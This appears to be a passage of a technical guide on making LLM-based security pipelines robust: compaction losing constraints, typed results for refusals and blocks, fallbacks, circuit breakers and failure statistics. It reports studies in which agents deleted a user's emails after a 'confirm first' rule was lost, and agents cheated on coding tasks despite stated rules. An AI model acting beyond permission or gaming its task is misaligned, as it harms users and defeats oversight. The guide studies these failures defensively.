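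Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. In the program-rebuilding task, the first message contained three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The average summary by Opus 4.6 was missing 0.51 rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Salle and colleagues suspect that models keep what they need to continue the task and drop prohibitions because they can continue without them.

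Users can make a constraint slightly more likely to survive compaction. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, calling a constraint important raised the survival rate for one open model from 9.1% to 22.0%. Repeating the constraint or placing it near the end of the history also helped. Compacting earlier may help too, since up to about 90% of constraints survived in one type of history when it was only 10,000 tokens long, but the agent then has to compact more often.

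### Whether the agent then breaks the rule

Losing an instruction does harm only if the agent then does something the instruction forbade. Wang and colleagues tested this after a widely reported incident in which a Meta employee told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her inbox. They asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete but take no action until told. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the researchers sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

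The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). The request to continue may have encouraged the agent to act, but the difference between the two groups suggests that losing the constraint played a large part. When the researchers repeated the constraint immediately after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one published example, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, and repeating the constraint doesn't correct that.

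Santos-Grueiro found no such behaviour. In 90 runs with five models, no model proposed an action that broke a policy. But the policy was missing or damaged in only 20 of those runs, so the true violation rate in such runs could still be as high as about 14% (at 95% confidence). The tool descriptions in every run also hinted at the policy, so the models still had some guidance. The two experiments are compatible if an agent is most likely to break a lost rule when its summary and the user's next message both point towards the forbidden action.

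In the coding experiments, Salle and colleagues saw agents begin to cheat before the first compaction, when the rules were still in the context, so a missing rule can't explain why they started. Cheating may even cause the rule to be lost, since a model that is already breaking a rule may be less likely to include it in a summary.

### Keeping instructions out of the summary

The most reliable protection in these studies is to store instructions separately from the history. Wang and colleagues used a small model to read each user message, copy any constraint into a list and attach the list to every summary. This retained 90–95% of constraints, depending on the type of history. The researchers also asked models to choose between an action that respected the constraint and one that broke it. The models chose correctly 93–96% of the time with the list, compared with about 54% with ordinary summaries,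 little better than guessing. Changing the summariser's prompt to emphasise constraints helped less, and retention in the chat histories stayed below 40%.

A protected list can outgrow the space set aside for it. Santos-Grueiro tested 48 cases with limited space for policies. In 25 of them, a method that repeated every currently relevant policy word for word called the model with an incomplete set and gave no warning. When the program first checked whether the full set would fit, it stopped in those 25 cases instead of calling the model. For a security agent, the order about the payroll server belongs in the protected list, while the log lines can stay in the part of the history that the software can shorten.

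## Detecting each failure and choosing what happens next

The reply to a blocked request may contain no text, which crashes many programs. Programmers often prevent the crash by substituting an empty string:

```
text = first_text(reply) or ""
findings = extract_findings(text)
if not findings:
    record(alert, "no findings")
```

With this code, a blocked request to examine a malicious script produces an empty string, and the program records "no findings", as it would for a harmless script. The code hides a failure that previously caused a visible crash.

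The sample code in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons has a milder form of the bug. It handles blocks separately but returns an empty string for other finished replies without text. Anthropic says that Claude sometimes ends its turn normally with an empty reply, typically after tool results. Google's models may do this too. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes empty replies marked "STOP", the value for a normal finish, when the model read code changes from well-known open-source projects. Another post, *Gemini 3.0/2.5 API returns HTTP 200 with empty content*, reports the same after the model had used about 1,500 tokens for reasoning. These are individual users' complaints about preview models, but a program can easily guard against the problem by checking for text as well as the stop reason.

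### Giving every result a type

A more general remedy is to wrap every model call in a function that returns a typed result, which is a record of what happened together with any text. Six types are enough for most pipelines:

- **Complete:** the model finished, and the answer passed the checks its use requires.
- **Unverified:** the model finished, but the answer hasn't passed those checks.
- **Truncated:** the answer or the evidence behind it is incomplete.
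- **Declined:** the model didn't do the task and gave a refusal or excuse instead.
- **Blocked:** the provider's enforcement stopped the request.
- **Unavailable:** no usable answer arrived, for example because of an overload or a withdrawn model.

The pipeline passes only complete results to the next step. It must check completeness itself, because a provider can report that a model finished writing but not that its answer is complete. The record of each result should include the reason for any failure and the name of the model that answered.

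The type has to stay attached to the text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal assistant system in which this failed. A logging bug saved an HTTP 400 error page as if it were content. A language model then used the page to write an industry analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system delivered as a routine report. The model could not distinguish the error from real content. If the error had carried the type "unavailable", the program could have stopped before calling the model.

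An alternative is to raise a program error for each failure. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), offers this. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, a test that ends in a refusal typically scores zero by default, just as if the model had tried and failed. An option called "fail_on_refusal" raises an error instead. But some agent programs catch every error around their model calls and continue, and if they run in the same process as Inspect, they suppress this one too. A failure recorded as a typed result is harder to lose if the next step must check the type before reading the findings.

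### From signal to response

Providers use different names for similar outcomes. tianpan.co's *The finish reason your code never inspects* (2026) lists seven finish-reason values for Anthropic, five for OpenAI and nine for Google's Gemini. The table below assigns the most relevant ones to the six types.

| Signal | Type | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal finish with text ("end_turn", "stop", "STOP") | Unverified | Run the checks, and mark the result complete if it passes |
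| Normal finish without text | Unavailable | Correct the message format or ask the model to continue, then use a backup |
| Normal finish, but the text declines the task | Declined | Add missing facts about the job, or use a backup |
| Output limit reached ("max_tokens", "length", "MAX_TOKENS") | Truncated | Raise the limit or continue the answer |
| Window full ("model_context_window_exceeded") | Truncated | Split or shorten the input |
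| Fewer input tokens reported than the program sent | Truncated | Find what trimmed the input, and send it in pieces |
| Filter intervened ("refusal", "content_filter", "SAFETY") | Blocked | Use a permitted backup or a person |
| Error 400, prompt too long | Unavailable | Split the input |
| Error 429 or an error in the 500s | Unavailable | Wait and repeat, then use a backup |
| Error showing that the model or account is disabled | Unavailable | Use a backup and tell an administrator |
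| Any value the program doesn't recognise | Unverified | Hold the result and tell the team |

The last row matters because providers add new values. Gemini has one for text that appears to recite existing material ("RECITATION") and another for sensitive personal information ("SPII"), and a log analysis could plausibly trigger either.

A program should also check the stop reason before it runs any tool the model requested. Otherwise, it may run a command from an answer that a filter cut off.

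Each of these rules needs a test to show that it works. Wu's system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which kept passing during most of the 22 incidents in the study, and a person reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. In one case, 67 checks had been running empty commands for months. Wu recommends deliberately breaking the system to see whether each check detects the fault. For a model call, a team can save one example of each kind of reply in the table, feed them to the pipeline and confirm that it doesn't report any of the failures as "no findings". The study covers a single system, and Wu wrote it with help from the AI model that had helped build that system, so the 70% figure may not apply elsewhere.

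### Failures inside a finished answer

A list of typical phrases can catch many of an older model's refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) collected 144 GPT-4o refusals that included no reason, and 72% had identical wording. Newer models' refusals vary more in wording and include explanations, so a list of phrases will probably miss more of them.

A pipeline can instead require the model to report whether it examined the file, in a field that accepts only "yes", "partly" or "no". If the value is "no" or the field is missing, the result is declined. A model could still write "yes" and give a vague answer, so the ordinary checks on findings remain necessary.

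Those checks can fail as well. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* used Claude Opus 4.8 to label refusals, and the provider's filter blocked the labelling request on five examples. If a pipeline accepts any finding that its second model doesn't reject, a blocked check will count as approval. The check therefore needs its own typed result, and the finding stays unverified until the check is complete.

An empty search result is ambiguous in the same way as an empty answer. Ye and Dang (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent four queries to a commercial database with filters for job seniority and company size. All four returned HTTP 200:

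| Seniority | Employees | Records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | No filter | 160,884 |

The database required "vp" and a comma in the range, so it found nothing for "vice_president" and ignored the range with a hyphen. A security agent could make the same mistakes in a log search and conclude that a user never logged in, or mistake a year of logins for one day's.

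*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) uses a simple identity to catch ignored filters. Let A be the other conditions in a query and C the condition being tested. If N is the number of records the database returns, then

N(A and C) + N(A and not C) = N(A)

If the database applies the size filter, a query for vice presidents inside the range returns 28,417 and a query for those outside it should return 132,467, which add up to 160,884. If the database ignores the filter, both queries return 160,884, and the sum is twice what it should be. The calling program can run the extra queries without involving the model.

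Checking that the matching and non-matching records add up to the total doesn't catch an unknown word like "vice_president" if the database treats it as an ordinary value. The matching count is then zero and the non-matching count equals the total, so the check passes. Comparing the word with the list of values the database accepts would expose the mistake.

### When to repeat a call

Retrying a call can get past a brief overload or correct a chance error. A model's output is partly random, so a model that returned broken JSON may well return valid JSON the next time. Retrying won't fix an oversized input, which will be just as long on the second attempt, and a policy block will usually recur.

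*The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, recorded six blank answers from Claude Fable 5 among 236 questions, each with three recorded attempts. In a larger run with reworded questions, safety guardrails caused all 47 of the model's failures.

Repeating a call too quickly can prolong an overload. In *FailureAtlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 agents against a simulated provider that briefly returned errors. The agents all waited the same fixed time before retrying, so their requests arrived together and exceeded the rate limit in every round. A quarter of the requests failed permanently.

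The usual solution is exponential backoff with jitter. Each agent waits a random time before retrying: up to, say, 2 seconds before the first retry, 4 before the second and 8 before the third. By the third retry, 100 agents that failed together send about 12 requests a second on average instead of 100 at once.

Retries also need a limit that covers every layer of the software. If a code library, a gateway and the pipeline each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 calls. Anthropic recommends a separate retry budget for each request, because an agent and its subagents may all get refusals in the same turn.

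An attempt limit can produce a truncated result. When one of Anthropic's built-in tools, such as web search, reaches its limit of ten steps, the reply has the stop reason "pause_turn", and the program must send it back for the model to continue. Anthropic's sample code makes up to five requests in a loop, then returns the last reply even if the model is still paused.

### How Anthropic's fallback works

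Anthropic can send a blocked request to another Claude model within the same API call. The customer either lets Anthropic choose the backup or names up to three models in order. Some features of this service are easy to misunderstand:

1. Only a classifier's decision triggers it. If the first model is overloaded or returns a server error, the customer receives that error, even though the backup may be free.
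2. If the backup is overloaded or over its rate limit, Anthropic returns the original refusal. The reply may name a model to try directly, but a program that looks only at the stop reason will see an ordinary block.
3. After a switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the backup for about an hour. Anthropic doesn't guarantee this, so the first model may also return at any time.
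4. The reply names the model that answered. It also contains a marker where one model took over from another, but a later turn that went straight to the backup has no such marker.

The third feature avoids a pointless attempt on every turn, but one flagged script can leave the backup handling the harmless steps that follow. The backup may also lack the first model's private reasoning, because most Claude models can't read the stored reasoning of Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. In that case, it receives only the conversation and the tool results.

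If the classifier intervenes midway through a streamed answer, the backup model continues from what the first model had written, but the message at the start of the stream still names the first model. A program that logs the model's name from that message will attribute the whole analysis to the first model. Without streaming, Anthropic discards the partial answer and the backup starts again.

The service also doesn't work for batches, and it has no recommended backup for the "reasoning_extraction" category, where Anthropic advises changing the prompt. Calls made from inside a tool don't inherit the setting. A team should therefore count both blocks and backup answers, as Anthropic recommends, and investigate when there are more blocks than backup answers.

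Wu's study shows why a fallback needs its own alert. One component couldn't find a configuration file, switched to an unfiltered mode, and stayed in it for five days. It logged the switch, but nobody read the entry.

### Testing the backup and giving it enough capacity

A backup model that handles blocked requests will receive mostly malware, exploits and attack logs, so its accuracy on ordinary alerts is a poor predictor of how well it will handle them. A team should test it on the kinds of requests that the first model didn't answer.

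Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* compares 66 combinations of models and reasoning settings for security operations. None was clearly best, because there were trade-offs among accuracy, speed, cost and consistency. More reasoning didn't guarantee a better analysis. A team therefore can't assume that the second-best model on a general ranking is its best backup, or that raising the reasoning setting will make up for a weaker model.

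The load on the backup is also uneven. On a normal day, the made-up company's provider blocks 110 calls, or about five an hour. If the investigation of an intrusion makes 2,000 calls in four hours and the provider blocks 60% of them, the backup receives 300 an hour, about 65 times as many. The real load would be higher, because later calls in the same conversations also go to the backup. A rate limit of 100 requests an hour would be enough for normal days but too low for the investigation.

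Some faults appear only under heavy load. Pandey and Singh tested a program that stored conversation histories and passed them to a second provider when the first failed. With five conversations at once, it preserved nearly all of the context. With 100, the preservation score fell to about 28% because the program mixed up the histories. Every request still returned HTTP 200, so the status codes did not reveal the fault. In a security pipeline, the backup could analyse one customer's alert with another customer's evidence. Keeping a separate copy of each history fixed the problem.

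### Two models that decline the same requests

Suppose two models each decline 2% of requests. If their decisions are independent, both decline 2% × 2% = 0.04% of requests, or 20 of the company's 50,000 daily calls. If the second model declines 40% of the requests the first declined, both decline 2% × 40% = 0.8%, or 400 calls, which is twenty times as many.

This can happen even if the models don't closely resemble each other. Suppose 5% of requests contain attack code, and each model declines 40% of those at random and none of the others. Each model then declines 2% of all requests. Two models would both decline 16% of the requests with attack code (40% × 40%), which is 0.8% of all requests. With a third model that has the same refusal rates, all three would decline 0.32% of requests, compared with 0.0008% if their refusals were fully independent. Attack vocabulary, which Campbell links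 to refusals, is a plausible shared cause.

Measured overlaps between models' refusals are often high. *FalseReject* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 67% of the prompts that GPT-4.5 refused, while GPT-4.5 refused about 77% of those that Claude refused. For some open models, the overlap exceeded 80%. If 67% applied to the example above, both models would decline 1.3% of requests. But these are 2025 models, and the prompts were chosen to provoke refusals, so even two unrelated models would often refuse the same ones by chance.

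Newer figures suggest that filters differ a lot between companies. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) screened several models with the same 7,664 prompts from public refusal benchmarks. Anthropic's classifier stopped 794 of them for Claude Opus 5, compared with 146 policy blocks for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 38 and 19 for two Gemini models. OpenAI's filter let through at least 648 of the 794 prompts that Anthropic's classifier stopped, since it blocked only 146 in total. If the two filters blocked prompts independently, they would share about 15 blocks, but the actual overlap could be as high as 146, almost ten times that. The prompts covered general subjects, and GPT-5.6 Sol may have declined some of the 648 in its own words.

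A second model from the same company may be less useful against blocks. *RefusalBench* tested biological research prompts with any provider filters in place, and found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Refusal rates among the 14 models from other providers ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% and didn't cluster by company, so the particular model matters and changing providers offers no guarantee either. The results may differ for security requests.

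### Choosing a backup

The five main kinds of backup protect against different failures:

| Backup | Useful when | Weak point | Who receives the evidence | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same provider, another model | One model is overloaded, withdrawn or too strict | A lost account or a provider-wide outage | The same company | Ordinary usage fees |
| Another provider | The first provider is unavailable | Attack material may trigger both filters | A second company | A second contract, set of prompts and round of tests |
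| Open-weight model on own hardware | Hosted models are blocked or unavailable | Limited capacity, possibly weaker answers | Nobody outside | Hardware and skilled staff |
| Fixed rules | No model is available | New or unusual attacks | Usually nobody outside | Writing and updating the rules |
| A person | The case needs judgement | Large volumes, nights and weekends | Nobody outside | Working time |

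A backup model is meant for legitimate work, so its use should comply with the terms of every provider involved. Anthropic publishes a list of the models it permits as fallbacks, and UK AISI lists Claude Opus 4.8 as the only one for Fable 5. Other providers will have their own rules on security work and may also require verified access. If a provider prohibits the work, the pipeline should stop and refer the request to a person. It shouldn't automatically reword blocked requests until one gets through.

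An open-weight model on a company's own hardware is the most independent of the model backups, as the Hugging Face investigation showed. It isn't subject to a provider's filter, although it may still refuse requests on its own. DeGrazia writes in *When Frontier Models Say No* that local models also avoid provider rate limits and can cost less for large volumes of data. DeGrazia teaches a course on local models but doesn't recommend using only those.

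Getting the model file is easy, but the team also needs enough computing power, an isolated place for hostile files and a tested way to load the logs. If a suitable server rents for $20 an hour, keeping it on all month costs about $14,400, while using it for ten hours during an incident costs $200. Renting only during incidents is reasonable if the team has rehearsed the setup and knows that it takes, say, an hour rather than two days.

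Smaller models run on less hardware but depend more on outside information. For the SANS Internet Storm Center, Bruneau asked a local Gemma 4 model about malware hashes. The model wrote useful summaries when it had the right websites to consult, but the immediate risk verdict came from VirusTotal, a service that checks files against the results of many antivirus scanners. A lookup may therefore be a better backup than a second language model for files that scanners have already identified, though it can't explain a new script.

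An analyst can replace a blocked call, but not often. If each replacement takes five minutes, replacing the 1,200 blocked calls in the investigation would take 100 hours.

### Failing open, failing closed and escalating

A pipeline needs a rule for each action it might take when a result is incomplete: fail open, fail closed or pass the decision to a person. In a power failure, for example, a fire exit should fail open by unlocking, and a bank vault should fail closed by staying locked.

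| Action under consideration | What to do without a complete result |
| --- | --- |
| Close the alert | Don't close it. Hold it for a short time or escalate it |
| Escalate the alert | Escalate it anyway, and state which step failed |
| Isolate the host | Ask a person immediately, with a fixed rule for what happens if nobody answers |

Closing an unexamined alert would be failing open, since it could let an attack through. This is safe only if a fixed rule is enough to clear the alert without the model, for example when the alert is about an approved backup script whose hash matches the company's record.

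Isolation is harder because both mistakes do damage. Let p be the probability of a real attack, W the harm from waiting for a person during a real attack and D the cost of disconnecting a harmless machine. Automatic isolation is better than waiting if

p × W > (1 − p) × D, or p > D/(D + W)

Suppose waiting during a real attack does 50 points of harm. If disconnecting a harmless laptop does 1 point of harm, the threshold for isolating it is 1/51, or about 2%. If disconnecting a harmless payroll server does 100 points, the threshold is 100/150, or about 67%. An unexamined alert has a 0.2% chance of being real, so the pipeline should not isolate either machine just because a server error stopped the analysis.

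A block is different because it is evidence that the alert is real. At the rates assumed earlier, the provider blocks 60% of calls about real attacks and 0.1% of the others. It therefore blocks the fourth call, which examines the suspicious file, for 12 of the 20 real attacks and about 10 of the 9,980 false alarms. An alert whose fourth call is blocked would have about a 55% chance of being real, which is enough to isolate the laptop but not the payroll server. The block rates are invented, and a company would have to measure its own before acting on them. But if they are roughly right, the program that reports a block as "no findings" discards one of its best warning signs.

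Many teams will want a person to approve the action even for the laptop. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports that the 536 IT and security professionals in a SANS survey were comfortable letting AI classify threats, but much less comfortable letting it confirm that an attack was real. Two-thirds said AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year. Matt Bromiley, a SANS instructor, advises checking AI output in proportion to how much harm a mistake would do, and the threshold is a numerical version of that advice.

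### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is code that stops calling a service after repeated failures. While the breaker is open (blocking calls), the pipeline sends work directly to the backup or holds it. After a set time, the breaker lets one or two test calls through, and if they succeed, normal traffic resumes. This avoids sending the provider thousands of requests that would fail and keeps each alert from waiting through a full round of retries.

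Outages and policy blocks should have separate circuit breakers. An outage affects every call, so one breaker can cover the whole service. Blocks come in clusters, so the overall block rate can stay low even when one group of calls is heavily affected. On the day of the hypothetical company's investigation, 2.5% of all calls were blocked, so a breaker set to open at 5% would have stayed closed.

Each investigation could have its own breaker that opens after five blocks in any 20 consecutive calls. At a 60% block rate, it would open after about eight calls on average and send the rest of the work to a permitted backup. At the 0.1% rate for ordinary alerts, it would almost never open by mistake. The breaker should reroute only its own investigation, so that ordinary alerts stay with the better model.

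Protective code can also cause an outage. Pandey and Singh describe a bug in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway that connects programs to several model providers. The gateway counted the requests in progress to enforce a limit, but some provider errors ended a request without reducing the count. As errors accumulated, the count reached the limit, and the gateway rejected every new request although none was running. Giving each count an expiry time prevents this. A circuit breaker likewise needs a way to close again automatically, and an alert if it stays open.

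### Limits on the human queue

Escalation works only if someone has time to read the alert. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) cites a 2025 SANS survey in which two-thirds of security operations teams couldn't keep pace with their alerts.

Suppose the made-up company has five analysts on duty each day, each reviewing four alerts an hour for eight hours. Together they can review 160 alerts a day. The pipeline normally escalates 119, which leaves room for 41 more. The analysts could also review the roughly 22 alerts a day with a blocked fourth call, but not every alert during an outage. One hour without a model leaves about 417 alerts unexamined, which would take about ten days to clear using the spare capacity.

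During a short outage, it is better to hold most alerts and analyse them when the service returns. On average, fewer than one of the 417 would be a real attack. Fixed rules can pick out the alerts that shouldn't wait, such as those involving a payroll server or a known malicious file, and send them to a person immediately. Each held alert needs a deadline, because an outage that seemed short may last all day. The pipeline should release the backlog gradually, since 417 alerts require 2,085 calls and could exceed the rate limit again.

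The queue needs a fixed limit and an order of priority. If alerts are handled in order of arrival, a real attack can wait behind hundreds of false alarms from the outage. Once the queue is full, the remaining alerts should keep the status "not examined". The shift leader should see how many there are, and can then call in more analysts, extend the deadline or accept the risk.

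## Measuring failures, and how small rates add up

A shift leader can count the alerts marked "not examined", but that count leaves out silent failures. Even a low rate of silent failures adds up over several calls. Suppose each of the five calls on an alert fails silently 0.2% of the time. The chance that none of them fails silently is 0.998^5, or 99.0%, so about 1% of alerts contain at least one silent failure. In the made-up company, that is about 100 of the 10,000 alerts each day.

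In general, if each of n calls fails with probability p, the share of cases with at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Failure rate per call | Alerts with five calls | Investigations with 40 calls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.2% | 1.0% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 33% |
| 2% | 9.6% | 55% |

A failure rate that seems tolerable for triage can therefore be far too high for an agent. A team that wants 99% of its 40-call investigations to have no silent failures would need a rate of about 0.025% per call, or one in 4,000.

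### What correlation changes

The formula assumes that failures are independent, which they often aren't. At a rate of 0.2%, the company has 100 failed calls a day whether or not the failures are correlated. They affect 100 alerts if each occurs on a different alert, but only 20 if all five calls on an alert always fail together. Independent failures already affect close to 100 alerts, so correlation can hardly raise the number and may lower it a lot.

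As with policy blocks, which alerts the failures hit matters much more. If the failures are spread evenly, they hit a real attack about once every five days. If all 100 fell on the calls about real attacks, they would hit all 20 attacks every day.

Calls also depend on the results of earlier calls. If the second call searches the wrong user's records, the alert's record will be wrong even if the third call reports the results accurately. A failure rate measured by testing each call separately with correct inputs doesn't include these errors.

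### Failures in a benchmark of investigations

The incident-analysis benchmark by Jajodia and colleagues shows how such chains fail in practice. Their agent received one question about an incident at a time. It planned a command, ran it, summarised the output and repeated this until it answered, gave up or ran out of turns. The researchers removed hints from the questions. For example, they asked whether there was any evidence of a port scan and, if so, where it came from, rather than which address had scanned the network's ports. A Gemini model graded the answers against known solutions.

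The table shows how seven of the 11 models failed, as a share of all questions. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Gave up | Wrong answer | Hit the step limit | Total failure | Share of its answers that were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.3% | 23.1% | 62.9% | 94.3% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 11.4% | 42.6% | 22.7% | 76.7% | 65% |
| o3-mini | 0.9% | 58.1% | 0.4% | 59.4% | 59% |
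| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 45.4% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.4% | 23.6% | 0% | 31.0% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 0.4% | 14.9% | 3.9% | 19.3% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.6% | 11.5% | 5.2% | 18.3% | 12% |

The smallest Llama model mostly failed by running out of steps, often because it repeated the same command. The largest Llama model failed less often but gave almost twice as many wrong answers, because it reached an answer more often. For o3-mini, nearly every failure was a wrong answer. A program can detect that an agent has given up or reached its limit, but a wrong answer looks like a right one, so a model that fails less often can still produce more failures that are hard to detect.

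GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely gave up, and they gave fewer wrong answers than any of the older models. They reached the step limit slightly more often than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because they kept trying. Wrong answers still made up 77% of GPT-5's failures and 63% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Both models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since, so current failure rates are probably lower.

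Hallucination was among the three main causes of failure for the two smaller Llama models and o3-mini. For the two newest models, Jajodia and colleagues list only wrong commands and dependence on an earlier question. If a model fails to extract a malicious PDF from recorded traffic, for example, it can't answer any later question about that PDF.

This dependence is one reason failures cluster. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have answered every question correctly in four or five of the 25 incidents, but it did so in eight. GPT-5 answered every question correctly in five incidents, close to the four or so expected if its mistakes were independent, so its results provide little evidence of clustering.

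GPT-5 initially triggered policy-violation errors on the study's defensive questions. The researchers worked around these errors so that the model could attempt every incident, and they repeated incomplete runs. The 19.3% therefore leaves out policy blocks and interrupted work, both of which a security team would experience as failures.

The models may also have seen public solutions to these exercises in training. To check, Jajodia and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on seven network investigations published after the models' training data ended. Claude still beat GPT-4o, which the researchers took as a sign that leaked solutions had little influence. But both models scored lower than on the benchmark's own network questions, with Claude falling from 69% to 60% and GPT-4o from 51% to 37%. The drop could mean that leaked solutions had raised the benchmark scores, or that the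 new investigations were harder.

### How many tests are enough

GPT-5 did much better at sorting alerts than at investigating incidents. It correctly dismissed all 80 false alarms in the benchmark and recognised 52 of the 55 real attacks. However, 80 false alarms are too few to rule out a meaningful error rate.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce such a clean result at least 5% of the time is

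p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

This upper limit, at 95% confidence, is about 1% for 300 trials without a failure and 3.7% for 80. If GPT-5 wrongly escalated 3.7% of the made-up company's 9,980 false alarms, analysts would receive about 370 extra alerts a day. A similar calculation for the three missed attacks gives a miss rate of up to 13.5%, or nearly three of the company's 20 attacks a day.

To show that a failure rate is below 0.2%, a team needs about 1,500 trials without a failure. A random sample of 1,500 of the company's calls would include only about three that concern real attacks, too few to measure the failure rate on attacks. The team should sample those calls separately. Collecting 300 real attacks takes 15 days, or less if the team replays records of past attacks.

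The trials also have to be independent. If all five calls on an alert tend to succeed or fail together, 300 calls from 60 alerts give little more information than 60 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 5%. Reviewers have to notice the failures too. If they catch only half, finding none in 300 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

### What to count

Six measures cover the failures that a pipeline can count during normal work:

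| Measure | Count | Out of | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal rate | Finished answers that decline the task | Calls for that task | Vague answers |
| Block rate | Requests that a classifier stopped, including those a backup then answered | Calls for that task | Later requests sent straight to the backup |
| Truncation rate | Answers cut off and inputs shortened | All calls | Trimming by software that keeps no record |
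| Unsupported claims | Claims that fail a comparison with the evidence | Claims checked | True statements that don't support the conclusion |
| Fallback share | Answers written by a backup model | All answers | Whether the backup's answers were any good |
| Human overrides | Verdicts that an analyst changed | Verdicts that an analyst reviewed | Mistakes in alerts that nobody reviewed |

A team should calculate these separately for each task, because an average can hide a weak step. In the incident benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved all the questions about how attackers had explored a network but only 64% of those about stolen credentials.

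The block rate can be much lower than the fallback share. Suppose a classifier blocks the tenth request of a 40-request investigation, the backup answers it instead, and Anthropic sends the remaining 30 requests straight to the backup. The block rate is 2.5%, because only one request was blocked, but the backup wrote 31 of the 40 answers, or 78%.

The marker that shows where one model takes over from another in a reply also gives the category of the block. According to the documentation for Inspect, UK AISI's testing tool, this category is lost when a fallback model answers, so a team using Inspect would need to look for it in Anthropic's raw reply.

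Overrides mostly reveal unnecessary escalations, because analysts rarely see closed alerts. A low override rate can also mean that busy analysts accept whatever the model suggests. Reviewing a small sample of closed alerts finds few missed attacks. Suppose the company closes 9,880 alerts each day, one of which is a real attack, and reviews 50 of them. It has about a 0.5% chance of finding that day's attack, so it would find one about every 200 days. The sample is more useful for finding failed calls, such as a file that the model never examined, because these also occur on false alarms.

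The number of steps an agent takes is easy to record and may help identify wrong answers. In the incident benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged about 4.5 steps when it answered correctly and about seven when it answered wrongly. On the hardest incidents, GPT-5 showed the reverse, taking fewer steps when it was wrong than when it was right. A team would have to check whether step count is a useful signal for its own model.

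### Forcing each failure to happen

Some failures are too rare for a team to wait for. A forced-failure test is like a fire drill, in that it shows whether the response works but not how often a fire will break out. In a test copy of the pipeline, a team can produce each failure deliberately:

| Failure | How to force it | What should happen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy block | Return a simulated block, once without text and once with half an answer | The program discards the partial text and uses a permitted backup |
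| Refusal by the model | Return a saved answer that declines the task | The pipeline records that nobody examined the file |
| Input too long | Send a log longer than the context window | The program splits the log |
| Window fills during the answer | Send a log that leaves room for only a few hundred tokens | The program marks the answer as truncated |
| Silent trimming | Put a unique, harmless line at the start, middle and end of a long log and ask for all three | The answer contains all three lines |
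| Disabled model | Request a model name that doesn't exist | A backup takes over and an administrator gets a message |
| Hallucination | Change one address in a correct answer | The comparison with the log rejects the answer |

The result of a test that fills the model's context window is easy to misjudge. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* describes the resulting answer as valid but limited, so the program may process it without any error. The test passes only if the alert's record shows that the answer is incomplete.

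In September 2025, Anthropic offered a test string that made its API return a refusal, so developers could test refusals on the real service. Frichette notes in *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* that the string stopped working in May 2026. Developers now need to simulate the refusal.

A simulated reply can go out of date. Anthropic's 2025 documentation showed a block with no explanation, while the current format includes details such as the category. A program tested only with the old format might crash on the new one or ignore the category. After any real block, the team can save the reply, remove any sensitive evidence and use it to update the test.

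### Testing again after a model changes

A result for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues gave several versions of GPT-4 the same task of detecting hateful posts. One version found 82% of them and another found only 41%. The second was more often right when it flagged a post, apparently because it applied a stricter definition of hate. If a pipeline's settings specify only "GPT-4", a similar change of version could halve the number of cases it catches without raising an error.

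A team comparing two versions of a model learns most by running both on the same cases. Suppose it runs 1,000 saved alerts through an old and a new model, which make 20 and 29 mistakes, and both are wrong on 17 of the same alerts. Only one model is wrong on another 15 alerts, and on 12 of those it is the new one. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur only about 3.5% of the time, which is reason enough to examine the 12 alerts before switching. If the 20 and 29 mistakes had come from two separate samples, the difference could easily be chance.

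One run of each model may also be too few. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times under identical conditions, with randomness set as low as possible. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on the harder incidents. One different command early in an investigation could change the rest of it.

The team should also repeat the tests on a schedule, because providers can change a model or its filters without changing its name. A compressed version of an open model can behave differently from the original.

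### When the measurement itself fails

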